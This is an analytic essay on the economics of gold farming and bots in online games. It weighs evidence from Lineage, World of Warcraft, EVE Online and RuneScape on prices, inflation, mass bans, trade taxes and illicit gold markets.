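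The researchers also compared the weekly number of suspected sales with the number on the two websites that dominated the Korean trade. The correlation was 0.47, while other kinds of trade had almost no correlation with the websites' numbers. This supports the method, although the correlation accounts for only about a fifth of the week-to-week variation. The suspected sales made up 5% of all trades. Using the websites' prices, Lee and colleagues estimated the whole Lineage trade at about $60 million a year, a quarter of the game's official sales in 2014.

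They also found that the trade became more concentrated as a server aged. Young servers had many competing suppliers, most of whom disappeared, and old servers had a few very large ones. Nobody has tested whether this changed the trade's effect on prices in Lineage, but in theory it could have, because a dominant supplier gains more from holding goods back than a small one does.

### What players noticed

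The psychologist Nick Yee collected players' opinions in a long-running survey called the Daedalus Project. His *Rethinking The Economy* (2006) quotes a Final Fantasy XI player who says farmers ruin the game "so that everything gets more and more expensive over time". A World of Warcraft player who taught economics disagrees, arguing that inflation would happen anyway and that farmers may even slow it, because they add little gold but a lot of rare resources. A Lineage II player recalls that people used to attack farmers in large groups, then decided the economy needed them and sometimes befriended them.

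These three accounts come from different games, and they could all be right. Yee thought that farming might affect each game differently and that its effect was hard to separate from the steady flow of gold to other players. Later accounts are just as mixed. Players of Aion 2 in Asia complain that bots drive up all prices, according to Mein-MMO's *Aion 2 must completely change its currency*. In World of Warcraft Classic in 2020, the reporter Cecilia D'Anastasio, quoted in HOLO's *Blizzard Entertainment Suspends 74,000 Players as Bot Mafias Wreak Havoc* (2020), found that some items had become cheaper because bots gathered them around the clock, while others had become more expensive because groups of bot owners hoarded them.

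Players can also correctly report that prices have risen but wrongly conclude that they are worse off. Engadget's *Time is money, friend!* (2007) describes seeing prices rise on every World of Warcraft server, but also reports the blogger Tobold's argument that the real currency is time. If a sword doubles in price while players earn three times as much gold an hour, it takes a third less playing time to buy.

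The opposite can happen too. Castronova gave an example in his expert witness report for Blizzard, which the legal blog Virtually Blind (2008) excerpted. A casual player goes hunting and comes back with 6 gold and an Essence of Water, an armour ingredient that sells for another 6. Suppose bots flood the market and the ingredient's price drops to 2. The player now earns 8 gold a trip instead of 12. If the game sells horses at a fixed price of 120 gold, a horse takes 15 trips instead of 10. The player could reasonably complain that bots have made horses unaffordable, even though no price has gone up. Some of the testimony about inflation may therefore be about falling income.

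### Whether the trade harms games

Blizzard commissioned that report for a lawsuit against MDY Industries, which made a bot called Glider. MDY charged $15 for the bot and had sold more than 100,000 copies by February 2008. Castronova calculated that a casual player needs 480 hours to reach the top level, or about eight months at two hours a day, while a bot that never stops needs 20 days. Blizzard therefore loses seven months of fees, or $105, for each Glider user. The company's lawyers claimed $10.5 million in lost subscriptions, which is $105 multiplied by 100,000.

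That sum assumes that every customer would have spent eight months levelling without the bot, and that nobody pays for extra months afterwards because of it. Both assumptions are doubtful. Many players see the top level as the start of the interesting part. One Glider user wrote under the extracts that the program let players enjoy group raids without spending a lifetime on preparation. In Tom's Hardware's *TG Daily interview*, Glider's programmer said that bots keep some customers who would otherwise quit, and that some of them open second accounts. But the programmer also thought that too many bots would eventually make everyone else think badly of the game, and Blizzard's lawyers quoted this in court.

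MDY also hired an economist, Koleman Strumpf. According to *Responses to Summary Judgment Motions Filed in World of Warcraft Glider* (Duranske, 2008), Strumpf found no convincing evidence that Glider harmed Blizzard and argued that it might bring in subscribers and playing time. Each side paid its expert, so neither report deserves much weight as a neutral estimate. Castronova's argument about the ordinary hunter's income is more useful than the damages figure because it explains how the harm would happen, and a researcher with sales records could check it.

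Castronova also described a vicious circle. Players who cannot earn enough buy gold, which raises its dollar price and attracts more bots. The bots then lower ordinary earnings and raise auction prices, so more players have to buy gold. In this argument, he left out that more bots also lower the dollar price of gold, which makes botting less profitable.

The best statistical case for harm to a whole game comes from Korea. Jun-Sok Huhh used records of which games customers played in internet cafés to study why people were abandoning Lineage II. *Empirical Study on the Decline of Lineage 2 in Korea* (2005) finds no consistent evidence that rival games such as World of Warcraft caused the decline, but it does find that trends in real-money trading had a larger effect on Lineage II than on the original Lineage. Huhh's methods included a Granger causality test, which checks whether past changes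 in one series help to predict later changes in another. This doesn't prove causation, because players who plan to leave may sell their belongings for cash first, and trading would then rise before playing time fell without causing the fall. Real-money trading also doesn't always ruin a game, since the original Lineage kept going for another decade with a large real-money trade.

Huhh's *Simple Economics of Real-Money Trading* (2008) considers how the trade affects a game through network externalities, meaning that a game is worth more to each player when more people play it. Lee and colleagues credit Huhh with pointing out that the trade had contributed to the commercial success of online games. In a mathematical model by Jung, Lee and colleagues (2011), where players can switch between buying and selling, real-money trading also benefits the company. Data from popular games were consistent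 with this result. But the model also has a most profitable quantity of items, so a company could gain from some trade and still lose from too many farmed goods.

*Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* cites work by Lehdonvirta suggesting that people who play for achievement or for immersion in the game world may see real-money trading as a benefit. Choi, in *A Study on the Regulation of Real Money Trade in On-line Game*, argues that it raises consumer welfare overall. But the gains may go to rather few people. A Korean study of Lineage II, *온라인게임 아이템거래 발생 원인 분석* (2007), found that item trading mattered little to most players. Demand came mainly from a minority who enjoyed upgrading equipment or fought in clan wars and sieges, and the main suppliers were professional workshops. If farmers crowd the hunting grounds that everybody uses, they may harm the majority of players,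 who seldom buy from them.

### Damage that prices miss

Blizzard told the court that it had received more than 465,000 reports from players that mentioned bots. One player complained that two bots were in the way and made it impossible to finish a quest. Another had cancelled an account after bots cleared a quest area for three days without a break. A forum user described team battles with 6 people and 34 bots on each side. Blizzard's lawyers picked these examples, and one angry player can file many reports, so we can't tell from the total how many players were affected. Still, the reports show that crowding and spoiled matches bothered a lot of people, and a price index would not measure either problem. Blizzard said it spent $970,000 a year dealing with bots and the complaints about them.

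Complaints may also leave out players who never work out what is wrong. Castronova pointed out that someone who has gained two levels while others gained twenty may conclude that the game is unfair, or that they are bad at it. Many players would blame Blizzard for the state of the economy and tell their friends. If bots get good enough, people who would rather play honestly may feel they have to run one to keep up. Castronova compared this to a desert road race in which every owner fits a robot driver because the others have, and the audience loses interest.

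Suspicion can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. *Gold Rush* (Ilioaia, 2013) describes a 2006 video, "Chinese Gold Farmers Must Die", in which World of Warcraft players hunt down characters they believe to be farmers and dance over the bodies. Players have no reliable way to check whether they are right. Ilioaia's interviews suggest that there is hostility to the trade but also a good deal of quiet participation in it, and that players keep renegotiating what counts as legitimate.

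The evidence on crime is thinner. Woo and colleagues mention farmers stealing accounts and financial information from their own customers, and Lee and colleagues mention identity theft and money laundering, but neither group measured how often these things happen or counted sellers' advertisements in the chat. Choi accepts that the trade is connected with cybercrime but blames the companies, because their bans push it out of sight. This plausibly explains fraud between buyers and sellers, who have nowhere to complain. It is less convincing for thefts from players who never bought anything, since stolen gold would still be worth money in a legal market.

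### The farmers nobody caught

All the studies of trade records detect farmers by looking for large amounts of money moving in recognisable patterns, so someone who farms for a few hours and sells to a friend looks like an ordinary player. Lee and colleagues think that even the professionals in the large stars kept their playing time short to avoid bot detection. Ban lists do not fully solve this problem, because they contain only the farmers that the company caught. If the company also looked for suspicious transfers of money, the ban rate in the stars would be high partly because the study and the company relied on the same evidence. Farmers missed by both are counted as ordinary players, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

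The other problem is the lack of a similar game without farmers. Aion has 41 identical servers and Lineage has fifty, but comparing prices on servers with many farmers and servers with few would not reliably show the farmers' effect, because farmers choose where to work. *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy* cites a finding by Xu and colleagues that the price of game currency is related to a server's population and to how densely its players are connected. A crowded server may attract farmers because it has more buyers, and its prices may be unusual for the same reason. A researcher could learn more by watching a single server when the number of bots suddenly changes, as it can when a company bans thousands of them at once.

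## What happened when bots were removed

In the first half of 2026, Old School RuneScape seems to have lost most of the bots in some of its busiest farming areas. Jagex had banned more than 6.2 million accounts that year by 2 June, according to Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again as Jagex bans 6.2 Million* (2026), and prices of the most heavily botted goods had risen by 40–90%. Anyone who blamed bots for inflation would have expected these prices to fall.

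A mass ban is a kind of natural experiment, an event that suddenly changes one condition while most others stay the same. It lets researchers compare the same game with many bots and with few, which avoids the problem that farmers choose which servers to farm on. The comparison is still imperfect because, in the same months, Old School RuneScape also added new content, raised its subscription price and reached a record number of players.

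### Old School RuneScape in 2026

Most of the evidence that the bots left comes from people who look for them. SirPugger, a YouTuber who investigates bot operations, reported finding none at one site for the first time in 20 years of playing. FlippingOldSchool, who makes videos about the game's market, said that Jagex had changed how it bans bots at the beginning of the year, causing major changes in the economy.

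Notebookcheck names two areas that emptied. One is the green dragons' territory in the Wilderness, a region where players can attack each other. The other is the hunting grounds for black chinchompas, small animals that players trap and throw as explosives. Both areas mainly supply goods rather than coins. The article gives one price range for all heavily botted goods, with no dated prices for dragon hides, dragon bones or chinchompas. It says prices have returned to an earlier level but doesn't say when they were at that level.

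Jagex's account fits the timing. In December 2025, Jagex's *Player Support* (2025) announced a new system for detecting people who sell gold for real money and said it had a very high success rate. Three months earlier, the company had also changed its penalties for buyers. Catching sellers could damage a farm more than catching harvesters, because a farm without sellers cannot turn its harvest into dollars.

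Jagex had banned bots before, though. Its *Protecting Game Integrity* (2017) reports 237,923 banned bots in one month. It banned 6.9 million accounts in 2023 and about 67,000 a week in early 2024, according to PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt after new big money owners say bots*. Jagex reported 4.29 million bans for 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Average per week |
|---|---|---|
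| October 2017 | 237,923 | 54,000 |
| 2023 | 6.9 million | 133,000 |
| Early 2024 | – | 67,000 |
| 2025, to early December | 4.29 million | 88,000 |
| 2026, to 2 June | 6.2 million | 280,000 |

The pace of bans in 2026 was about three times that of 2025, but a high number of bans is poor evidence that few bots are left. The 2023 bans did not clear the game of bots, and in September 2025 GamesRadar+'s *After report on MMO's bot problem, players bait piles of "clankers"* still called it a "bot hive".

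The number of bots at work is roughly the number that owners start each day multiplied by the number of days each one lasts. If owners start 12,000 bots a day and each lasts a week, 84,000 are at work. If they start 40,000 a day and each lasts one day, only 40,000 are at work, even though the company bans more than three times as many a day. Bans can also rise simply because owners start more bots. The empty hunting grounds and the higher prices are therefore better evidence of success than the 6.2 million bans.

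Jagex also deletes the coins that banned accounts hold. In 2025 it removed 26.8 trillion from Old School RuneScape, or about 6 million per ban. It reportedly removed more than 8 trillion in April 2026, over three times the monthly average for 2025, though Notebookcheck says only that the year's bans destroyed "trillions". Probably very few of the banned accounts held close to the 6 million average, because a bot that passes on its earnings every hour has little to confiscate. In April 2025, Jagex's *Player Support is Changing* (2025) credited investigations of real-money trading with removing 19.1 trillion coins, so bankers and dealers may have held much of the money.

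In early 2024 Jagex was removing about 900 billion coins a week. In 2025 it averaged roughly 550 billion a week, even though bans had gone up. Perhaps it was catching bots earlier, before they had earned much, or perhaps owners had learned to move their coins out faster.

Some of the banned accounts belonged to people who had done nothing wrong. Jagex puts its rate of mistaken bans below 1% and says that when it lifts a ban, the usual reason is that a hijacker had been using the account. If that rate applies to all of the year's bans, up to about 43,000 were mistakes. That would be a lot of wrongly banned accounts, but too few to affect a comparison of the game with and without bots.

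### What the higher prices mean

In theory, removing bots that collect coins should hold down prices in general, while removing bots that gather hides and chinchompas should make those goods more expensive. The reported increases are in the goods that bots used to gather. This matches the ore example in reverse, since a smaller supply should raise prices.

The price increases give a rough idea of how much supply disappeared. If players spend the same total on a good whatever its price (an elasticity of minus one), a 40% rise means supply fell by 29%, and a 90% rise means it fell by 47%. The falls would be 15% and 27% if buyers responded half as strongly to price, and 49% and 72% if they responded twice as strongly. These are net figures, because some people presumably went back to hunting dragons once hides were worth more, so the bots had been supplying more than the amount that disappeared.

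Bots may still have caused inflation. The 40–90% rise is net of any fall in the general price level. If the loss of coins had lowered all prices by 10%, scarcity alone would have raised the prices of botted goods by 56–111%, and bots would have been making most things more expensive while making hides cheaper. To find out, we would need the prices of goods that bots hardly supply, such as rare weapons. If those fell while hides rose, both parts of the theory would be right. If they didn't move, the bots' effect on inflation was probably small. Notebookcheck reports only on goods that bots farmed heavily, so we can't use its figures to measure that effect.

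Players who mostly bought hides and chinchompas had been getting a discount because of bots, and the bans ended it. The figures are evidence against the common complaint that bots made these players overpay. Players who gather these goods themselves gained, since each chinchompa now sells for more and the hunting ground is clear. Someone who traps 100 an hour and sells them at 10% below the old peak price would still be far better off than in a crowded field at the price when bots were active. A player who buys thousands to train a skill might reasonably have preferred the bots, at least for the lower prices.

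### Could something else have raised the prices?

The most obvious alternative explanation, that more people were playing and therefore buying, probably accounts for little of the 40% rise in prices. In April 2026 the game had over 250,000 players online at once, according to Mein-MMO's *Ancient MMORPG currently has 250,000 players, even though the developers have raised* (2026). That was only about 4% more than the 240,756 it had reached the previous August (PCGamesN, 2025). If supply stayed the same, 4% more demand would raise prices by 4% at an elasticity of minus one, or by 8% if buyers were half as sensitive to price. For it to raise prices by 40%, buyers would have to ignore price almost completely. New players also gather goods, which pushes prices down.

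The counts in this comparison include bots, so they may misstate the change in the number of people. If a fifth of the accounts online in August were bots and almost none were in April, the number of people would have grown from about 193,000 to 250,000, or by 30%.

The argument still holds because those people were playing outside the main game. The April peak came during Leagues, a temporary mode that, as one player on Reddit pointed out, has always drawn crowds. Jagex's *Old School RuneScape Makes A Demonic Pact With Players And Launches Leagues* (2026) explains that the mode runs on separate worlds, where everyone starts with a new character. A player in Leagues therefore adds to the count without buying dragon hides in the main game. Leagues may even have drawn some regular players away from the main game for its eight weeks, reducing both the demand for goods and the number of people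 gathering them. It began on 15 April and was due to end around 10 June, so Notebookcheck's article appeared while it was still running. Prices from later in the summer would better show the bans' lasting effect.

Updates to the game could also have changed prices. Deadman Annihilation, another temporary mode, arrived in January. Old School RuneScape Wiki's *2026* (2026) lists a new cow boss on 4 March, changes to combat between players on 25 March and convenience changes to gathering on 26 March. The combat changes could affect how dangerous it is to hunt in the Wilderness, and so how many people do it. Easier gathering should increase supply and lower prices, so it would not explain a rise. An update usually affects a few goods from a particular day, whereas the departure of bots should raise the prices of many otherwise unrelated goods that suit bots. Dated prices would quickly distinguish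 these explanations.

Jagex also raised the price of a subscription, on 10 March for new subscribers and from 9 April for most existing ones, though some older monthly subscriptions kept their rate (*Membership and Bonds Price Change*). A bot owner who loses accounts every week pays the new price for each replacement, so the increase makes each ban more expensive. This may have helped to keep bots out of the areas that only subscribers can enter. Consistent with this, Notebookcheck found the remaining bots running simple scripts in the free areas, although a cheap disposable bot would probably work there anyway. The increase came too late to explain a change that market watchers had noticed since January.

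The destruction of coins in the bans is the easiest of these explanations to dismiss, because removing money tends to lower prices. If anything, the confiscations hid part of the rise. Their effect may have been small in the short run, since many of the coins had not yet been sold to players and so had never reached the in-game market. The effect could grow over a few months, because players who used to buy gold would have less to spend. This should lower the prices of expensive equipment first.

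The bans remain the best explanation for most of the rise in the prices of botted goods, but the exact range of 40–90% is not very reliable because it comes from people who follow the market closely and may remember the most dramatic examples.

A power cut would avoid several of these difficulties. In March 2019, a grid failure left most of Venezuela without electricity for days, and the power failed again later that month. Many of the Venezuelans who hunted green dragons for a living would have had to stop. Nobody banned them, so no coins disappeared, and the timing did not depend on how much farming there was. If they had been holding down the price of hides, it should have risen within days and fallen when they returned. Prices of goods that Venezuelans did not farm would provide a comparison, and the second failure would allow the test to be repeated. The test would involve human farmers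 rather than bots, but a hide sells for the same price whoever collected it.

A short interruption might not move prices much, because traders who expect the farmers back next week can sell from stock and buyers can wait. A small price rise during the blackout would therefore not show that farmers had little effect in the long run. A permanent ban gives supply and demand more time to adjust, but it also allows more unrelated events to affect the comparison.

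### The earlier bans of 2011 and 2009

The original RuneScape changed more suddenly in October 2011. Jagex had limited free trade between players in 2007 and had recently restored it. Engadget's *RuneScape is losing the war on bots* reports that Jagex, in a letter, blamed the return of free trade for a sharp rise in gold farming. Jagex's *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All* then announced an update aimed at 98% of the bots in the game.

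Drain's *RuneScape dev panel highlights incredible success of bot bans* describes the update as an attempt to permanently stop all the popular "reflection" and "injection" bots, which played the game by reading its data as it ran or by inserting their own code into it. The bans removed existing accounts, and the update was supposed to leave their owners with no working program to use on new ones.

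Jagex presented the results at its annual fan event. By the end of the day the company had banned 1.5 million accounts, at up to 9,000 a minute, according to PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*. The magazine also reports 7.7 million bans "since Tuesday", so the total over several days may have been much higher.

According to Jagex, owners were creating 100,000–200,000 bot accounts every day before the update. At that rate they could have replaced the 1.5 million banned accounts in one or two weeks, so the bans alone would have achieved little. But new accounts from China and Korea fell from 173,000 a week to 953, a drop of more than 99%. Some owners may have moved their registrations to other countries, but the most likely reason for such a large drop is that new accounts had become useless without a program to run them.

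Player activity fell by 60%. If bots accounted for the whole drop, they had been playing one and a half hours for every hour that people played. But some of the drop may have come from people, since ordinary customers also used bots to speed up dull tasks, and some of them probably quit altogether. About 10% of the banned accounts had paid subscriptions. The figure also comes from Jagex, which was presenting its success to its fans, and the magazine does not explain how the company measured activity. Still, even a much smaller drop would have been obvious to anyone competing for the same trees.

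These reports contain no prices, so the 2011 ban is evidence about crowding but not about inflation. Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, blamed bots for both "the inflation and the deflation" in the game's economy. Bots could have raised the prices of some goods and lowered the prices of others. He put more weight on fairness, saying that half an hour of one person's play should be worth as much as anyone else's.

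CCP Games had tried something similar in EVE Online two years earlier. In June 2009, in Operation Unholy Rage, it closed thousands of accounts that it had linked to real-money trading, and it reported that server load fell by more than the number of closed accounts would suggest. A few bots can cause a large share of the load because they can run all day. If 2 accounts in 100 are bots that run all day and the other 98 belong to people who play for two hours a day, the bots do about 20% of the playing. Their share of the server load may be even higher, because people spend some of their playing time chatting or deciding what to do next.

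Bots can harm players who aren't buying or selling anything. When too many ships crowd into one part of space, the game slows down for everybody there. A bot that mines ore therefore takes ore from other miners and computing time from people who may have no interest in ore. The company can measure this effect directly through server load on the day of the ban, but server load is not evidence about prices.

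### Why bots come back

The ban of 2011 did not end gold farming in RuneScape. Jagex had to build a new detection system, BotWatch, the following year, and its *DevBlog* (2013) admitted that the battle lines had "shifted back and forth". In September 2013 the company introduced Bonds, a legal way to turn real money into coins. A week later, Jagex's *Bonds* reported that the wealth gold farmers were putting into the game had fallen by 81%. Whatever caused that fall, farmers must still have been supplying a fair amount two years after the ban.

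Jagex later described bots in the main game as a "completely manageable trickle". In *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, it said it was extending its efforts to Old School RuneScape, which had opened in 2013. By 2025, Jagex was banning about 32 times as many accounts in Old School as in the main game. Part of the difference must come from Old School's popularity. The bans do not show that the same owners moved across, though an owner whose scripts stop working in one game has a good reason to try the other.

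Bans also make the remaining bots more profitable. Suppose players spend 1,600 coins an hour on herbs, whatever the price, and 80 bots split that income equally. Each earns 20 coins an hour, which just covers its running cost. If the company bans half of them, the other 40 earn 40 coins each. Each bot picks more herbs per hour because the field is less crowded, and each herb sells for more. Each bot now makes a profit of 20 coins an hour, which gives its owner a reason to add more bots.

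That is worth doing only if the new account lasts long enough to pay for itself. If an account costs 200 coins to replace and makes a profit of 20 coins an hour, that takes ten hours. If the company takes ten hours on average to catch a bot, the number of bots in the field will settle at about 40. To get the number down to 20, the company would have to catch them in about three hours and twenty minutes, because each bot would then be making 60 coins an hour. To get down to ten, it would have to catch them in less than an hour and a half. Each improvement in detection produces a smaller reduction in bots, and the bots return if the company relaxes its detection.

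Human players can change this result. Suppose plenty of them will pick herbs for 50 coins an hour. Once bots are scarce enough for each harvester to earn that much, these players join in and keep earnings from rising further. Bots can then make at most 30 coins an hour after running costs, so they need nearly seven hours to pay for a new account. If the company catches them sooner, no bots are worth running. In this example, a fairly small improvement in detection could lead to people replacing the bots.

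This makes it a little worrying that players described the areas in Old School RuneScape as empty. Prices had gone up and the dragons were available, but apparently not many people had come to hunt them. They may have been busy with Leagues or found something they enjoyed more. While the areas stay empty, the first bot to return can sell at the higher price and hunt without competition. Alternatively, players may have used "empty" loosely to mean that they no longer had to queue.

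A company can also slow down owners who start again with new accounts. According to Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Grand Exchange*, new free accounts need 20 hours of play, 10 quest points and a total skill level of 100 before they can sell certain goods on the game's central market. If Jagex catches a bot on a new account after 15 hours, its owner has paid for electricity and earned nothing from those goods. This makes early detection much more valuable than a large confiscation later. The average ban in 2025 removed about 6 million coins, which would have been worth about $6 at the price Venezuelan farmers were getting in the late 2010s, and few owners would give up a profitable farm over a loss that small.

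When Jagex bans a farm, fewer coins are for sale, so their price in dollars tends to rise and the remaining farms earn more from each million. Scaring off buyers instead reduces demand, which lowers the price. Jagex banned 139,000 Old School accounts for real-money trading in 2025, and it said that its tougher treatment of buyers was meant to reduce demand. If that works, it lowers the reward for every farm, including undetected ones. Buyers are also paying customers, which may be why companies have often been slow to punish them.

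Game companies also have some reason to tolerate bots, since a bot's subscription brings in as much money as a player's. When the investment firm CVC bought Jagex for £900 million in 2024, a source close to the firm told the Financial Times that bots were part of the game's ecosystem, and that a player willing to pay for three accounts could have two bots. Players were furious. Jagex replied that the article did not reflect its strategy and published its ban figures. The figures for 2026 suggest that Jagex meant this, but they don't show how long it will keep paying to remove bots once the complaints die down.

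EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) describes programs that create accounts by the hundreds or thousands, so a farm doesn't have to start from nothing after a ban. Notebookcheck reported in June that some of Old School RuneScape's remaining farmers had switched to other methods, while others had paused and were holding large reserves of accounts until enforcement eased. There is little public evidence about what they have done since. If they return, the price of green dragon hides should start to fall, perhaps before anyone notices the bots.

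## What happened when game companies changed the rules

Bans leave the surviving bots with more to earn, so companies have also tried changing the rules that make farming worthwhile. They have taxed sales and restricted gifts between players, and some have started selling currency themselves. The best-studied case is Old School RuneScape. On 9 December 2021, Jagex introduced a sales tax on the Grand Exchange, the game's central market, together with an item sink, which destroys goods.

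The tax took 1% of the price from the seller, up to 5 million coins per item, and sales below 100 coins were exempt. Jagex used part of the proceeds to buy expensive equipment from players, which it then deleted. These purchases removed equipment from the game but no coins, since the coins went to the players who sold it. In theory, the tax should lower prices in general, while the purchases should raise the prices of the equipment Jagex buys.

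Jagex gave much the same reasoning when it proposed the plan that November. It said the tax would reduce the amount of gold in the game but not the number of items, which bosses and raids keep producing.

### What the tax and the item sink did

In *Market Interventions in a Large-Scale Virtual Economy*, Senan Hogan-Hennessy, Peter Xenopoulos and Claudio Silva analyzed daily prices and trading volumes from August 2021 to August 2022. The data came from players who use RuneLite, a popular program for running the game, and covered about 75% of players. The researchers used a different method for each of the three features of the new rules.

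The researchers first compared goods that sold for just under 100 coins with goods that sold for 100 or slightly more. A sale at 99 coins was untaxed and a sale at 100 was taxed one coin, but the goods should otherwise be much alike. If the tax discouraged trade, volume should drop suddenly at 100 coins. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. The researchers looked at prices from 80 to 120 coins in the first few weeks of the tax and found no drop distinguishable from chance.

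This test could easily miss a small effect because trading volumes vary enormously from one good to another. Sellers could also avoid the tax by charging 99 coins instead of 100, since they receive 99 either way.

At the other end of the price range, the tax rises by one coin for every 100 coins of price until the price reaches 500 million coins, then stays constant. Because the tax levels off there without a jump, the researchers used a regression kink design, which looks for a bend in the relationship between price and volume. They estimated that the tax reduced trading volume by 6.9% at this threshold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1–13%.

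Very few goods cost that much, though. 07.gg's *Market Report* (2021) lists prices for 50 items twelve days after the tax began, and only two were above 500 million: a scythe at 530 million and a shield at 1.18 billion. If players had some other reason to keep their scythes that month, it could have changed the estimate a lot. The 6.9% is therefore weak evidence that the tax slowed trade in the most expensive goods, and it doesn't show how the tax affected the thousands of goods in between.

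To measure the item sink's effect, the researchers compared price changes in the goods Jagex was buying with those in other expensive goods, a method known as difference-in-differences. Jagex started with 34 items and added 27 more a week later. Prices rose about 7% more in the first group than in the comparison group, and about 14.4% more in the second. The 95% confidence intervals in the paper's text are 5.0–9.6% and 11.9–16.9%, but the standard error in its results table implies a wider range for the second group, roughly 10–21%. With either range, the result is a price increase, as one would expect when someone starts buying up the supply.

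The comparison group is a weak point because the method assumes that prices in both groups would have moved alike without the sink. To avoid goods that the sink might affect indirectly, the researchers picked items whose prices had almost no correlation with those of the targeted goods, but such items are a poor guide to how the targeted goods' prices would have moved. Speculators may also have bought targeted items because they expected a rise, so some of the 7% and 14.4% may come from speculation rather than from the sink itself. The study found no clear change in the volume traded, but for the second group the margin of error runs from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 19%.

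The paper calls the higher prices inflation of luxury goods, but scarcity explains them better, as it does the price rises after the 2026 bans.

### Did the tax lower prices in general?

Prices fell after the tax. The study's index of all traded goods dropped by about 10 percentage points in the first few months of 2022 and then changed by no more than 5% until August. Pahta's index of 20 long-established goods rose by 19.1% in 2021 and fell by 16.1% in 2022. Pahta thinks the tax was the most likely reason for the fall.

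The tax was large enough to matter. Players in the data traded an average of 4.5 trillion coins' worth of goods a day, so a 1% tax would collect up to 45 billion coins a day, or about 16 trillion a year. That is in the same range as the 26.8 trillion that Jagex took from banned accounts in 2025. Most of the taxed coins seem to have left the game for good. Old School RuneScape Wiki quotes a Jagex developer's estimate that probably well over half of them vanish because the item sink does not need them. Items on a partial list of those deleted by May 2025 were worth 5.9 trillion coins at that month's prices, about a tenth of what the tax would have collected by then at the 2021–22 rate.

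But prices rose by another 9.5% in 2023, with the tax still in force. Pahta links the 2021 inflation partly to extra players during the pandemic, and if those players were leaving in 2022, prices could have fallen without a tax. Pahta's basket also contains older equipment that newer items have replaced, as well as coal, yew logs and runes, which bots gather, so the index can fall because bots are selling more of them. Pahta admits that both players and Jagex believed prices were rising while the index was falling.

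Jagex had first suggested a tax of 2%, and it raised the rate to that level on 29 May 2025 without a player vote, saying the game needed to remove more money to curb inflation. PC Gamer's *American RuneScape players are recreating the Boston Tea Party after Jagex hiked* describes players joking about the change, including one who dropped 28 cups of tea on a pier. Some of the complaints were reasonable, because Jagex kept the cap at 5 million coins. The tax now stops rising once a sale reaches 250 million. Someone who sells a 10-million-coin helmet pays twice as much as before, but someone who sells a shield for 1.18 billion still pays 5 million, or 0.4%.

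The tax also falls harder on honest traders than on some bots. A player who buys an item for 10,000 coins and resells it for 10,200 used to make 98 coins after a 1% tax, but loses 4 after a 2% tax. A bot that picks up coins from dead monsters pays no tax because it sells nothing.

### What the price of illicit gold shows

The researchers also recorded what seven websites charged for illicit gold. The price of a million coins averaged about $0.495 over the period, and sellers' prices stayed between $0.45 and $0.58. They found no break in the price series when the tax arrived and concluded that the new rules had not meaningfully affected real-money trading.

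The tax was too small for us to learn much from this test. A bot owner who sells hides on the Grand Exchange keeps 99 coins out of every 100, so producing a million coins takes about 1% more work. If the owner passed the whole cost on to customers, the price would rise from 49.5 cents to 50. Nobody could detect a half-cent rise when prices vary by 13 cents from one seller to another. The researchers also had no figures for the amount of gold sold, so they could have missed a change in the size of the trade.

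The illicit price of gold can hold steady during inflation, even though customers should pay less for coins that buy less. Farms close when the price no longer covers their costs and open when it is well above them. Over time, the price therefore depends mainly on the cost of farming, and changes in demand affect how much gold farms sell. In this case, the illicit price stayed flat while the general price index rose and then fell by about 10%.

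The price is more useful as evidence about bot owners' costs. At 49.5 cents per million coins, a bot that makes 500,000 coins an hour, roughly what Venezuelan players earned from green dragons, brings in about 25 cents an hour. That has to cover electricity, replacement accounts and the retailer's share. Bans tend to push the price up unless they also scare off buyers, so a lasting rise would be good evidence that enforcement was hurting farms. Anyone can check the price without the company's data.

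### The two official prices

Players can also get coins legally by buying a bond, which Jagex sells for real money. The buyer can trade it to another player for coins, and that player can redeem it for 14 days of membership. A bond's price in coins thus sets an official exchange rate. The paper gives two figures for this rate that cannot both be right. In one place it uses $1.45 per million coins, and in another it reports an average of $4.17, with a range of $2.50 to $6.50.

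A bond cost $6.99 for most of the period. At $1.45 per million coins, it would have sold for 4.8 million coins, and at $4.17, for only 1.7 million. A player's blog post from about 2018, *Old School RuneScape*, gives the price as 4.3–4.5 million, up from 2.5–2.8 million a year earlier. Pahta's data show a clear upward trend from 2015 to 2025. The $4.17 figure would be correct only if the price had fallen by more than half after 2018, so $1.45 is much more plausible. Perhaps 4.17 was the bond's price in millions of coins and somebody mislabelled it as dollars per million. That would give an exchange rate of about $1.68 per million, fairly close to $1.45.

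The choice affects how well the legal market appears to compete with the illicit one. Legal gold cost about three times as much as illicit gold at $1.45, but would have cost more than eight times as much at $4.17.

The official rate is no better than the illicit one as a measure of inflation. According to Pahta, the price of a bond in coins rose by about 900% in ten years. Part of the reason is that Jagex raised the cash price from $5.99 to $7.99 in May 2022 and to $8.99 in June 2024. Even allowing for that, a dollar bought nearly seven times as many coins in 2025 as in 2015. Pahta's index of ordinary goods shows no comparable rise. Players may have become better at earning coins, which would let them bid more for membership even if the price of food and logs stayed the same.

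### RuneScape without free trade

Jagex made its most drastic change much earlier, on 10 December 2007, when it ended free trade in the original RuneScape. Players could no longer make large transfers without getting something of similar value in return. Jagex also removed fights in the Wilderness, in which the winner took the loser's belongings, because a gold seller could have used them to deliver gold by letting the customer win.

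The rule change targeted the one-way transfer that completes a gold sale. Farms could still gather as much gold as they liked, but they could not easily deliver it to buyers. Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Botting* describes a drastic fall in the number of bots but gives no counts. Some bots stayed, since a player who runs one to avoid the dull work of training a skill doesn't need to send coins to anyone.

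Ordinary players could no longer give a friend an expensive sword, and those who played mainly for the fights in the Wilderness lost their reason to play. Jagex held a referendum and brought free trade and the Wilderness back on 1 February 2011. Gold farming rose sharply afterwards, and the mass ban followed that October.

According to Old School RuneScape Wiki's *Economy*, the market was already in deflation in January 2011, and prices fell further when free trade returned in February. If bots mainly cause inflation, prices should have risen. Swordfish, which players eat to recover health in combat, dropped from close to 500 coins to below 200, even though the return of the Wilderness should have made food more valuable. If players kept spending the same total on swordfish, this drop would take about two and a half times the supply.

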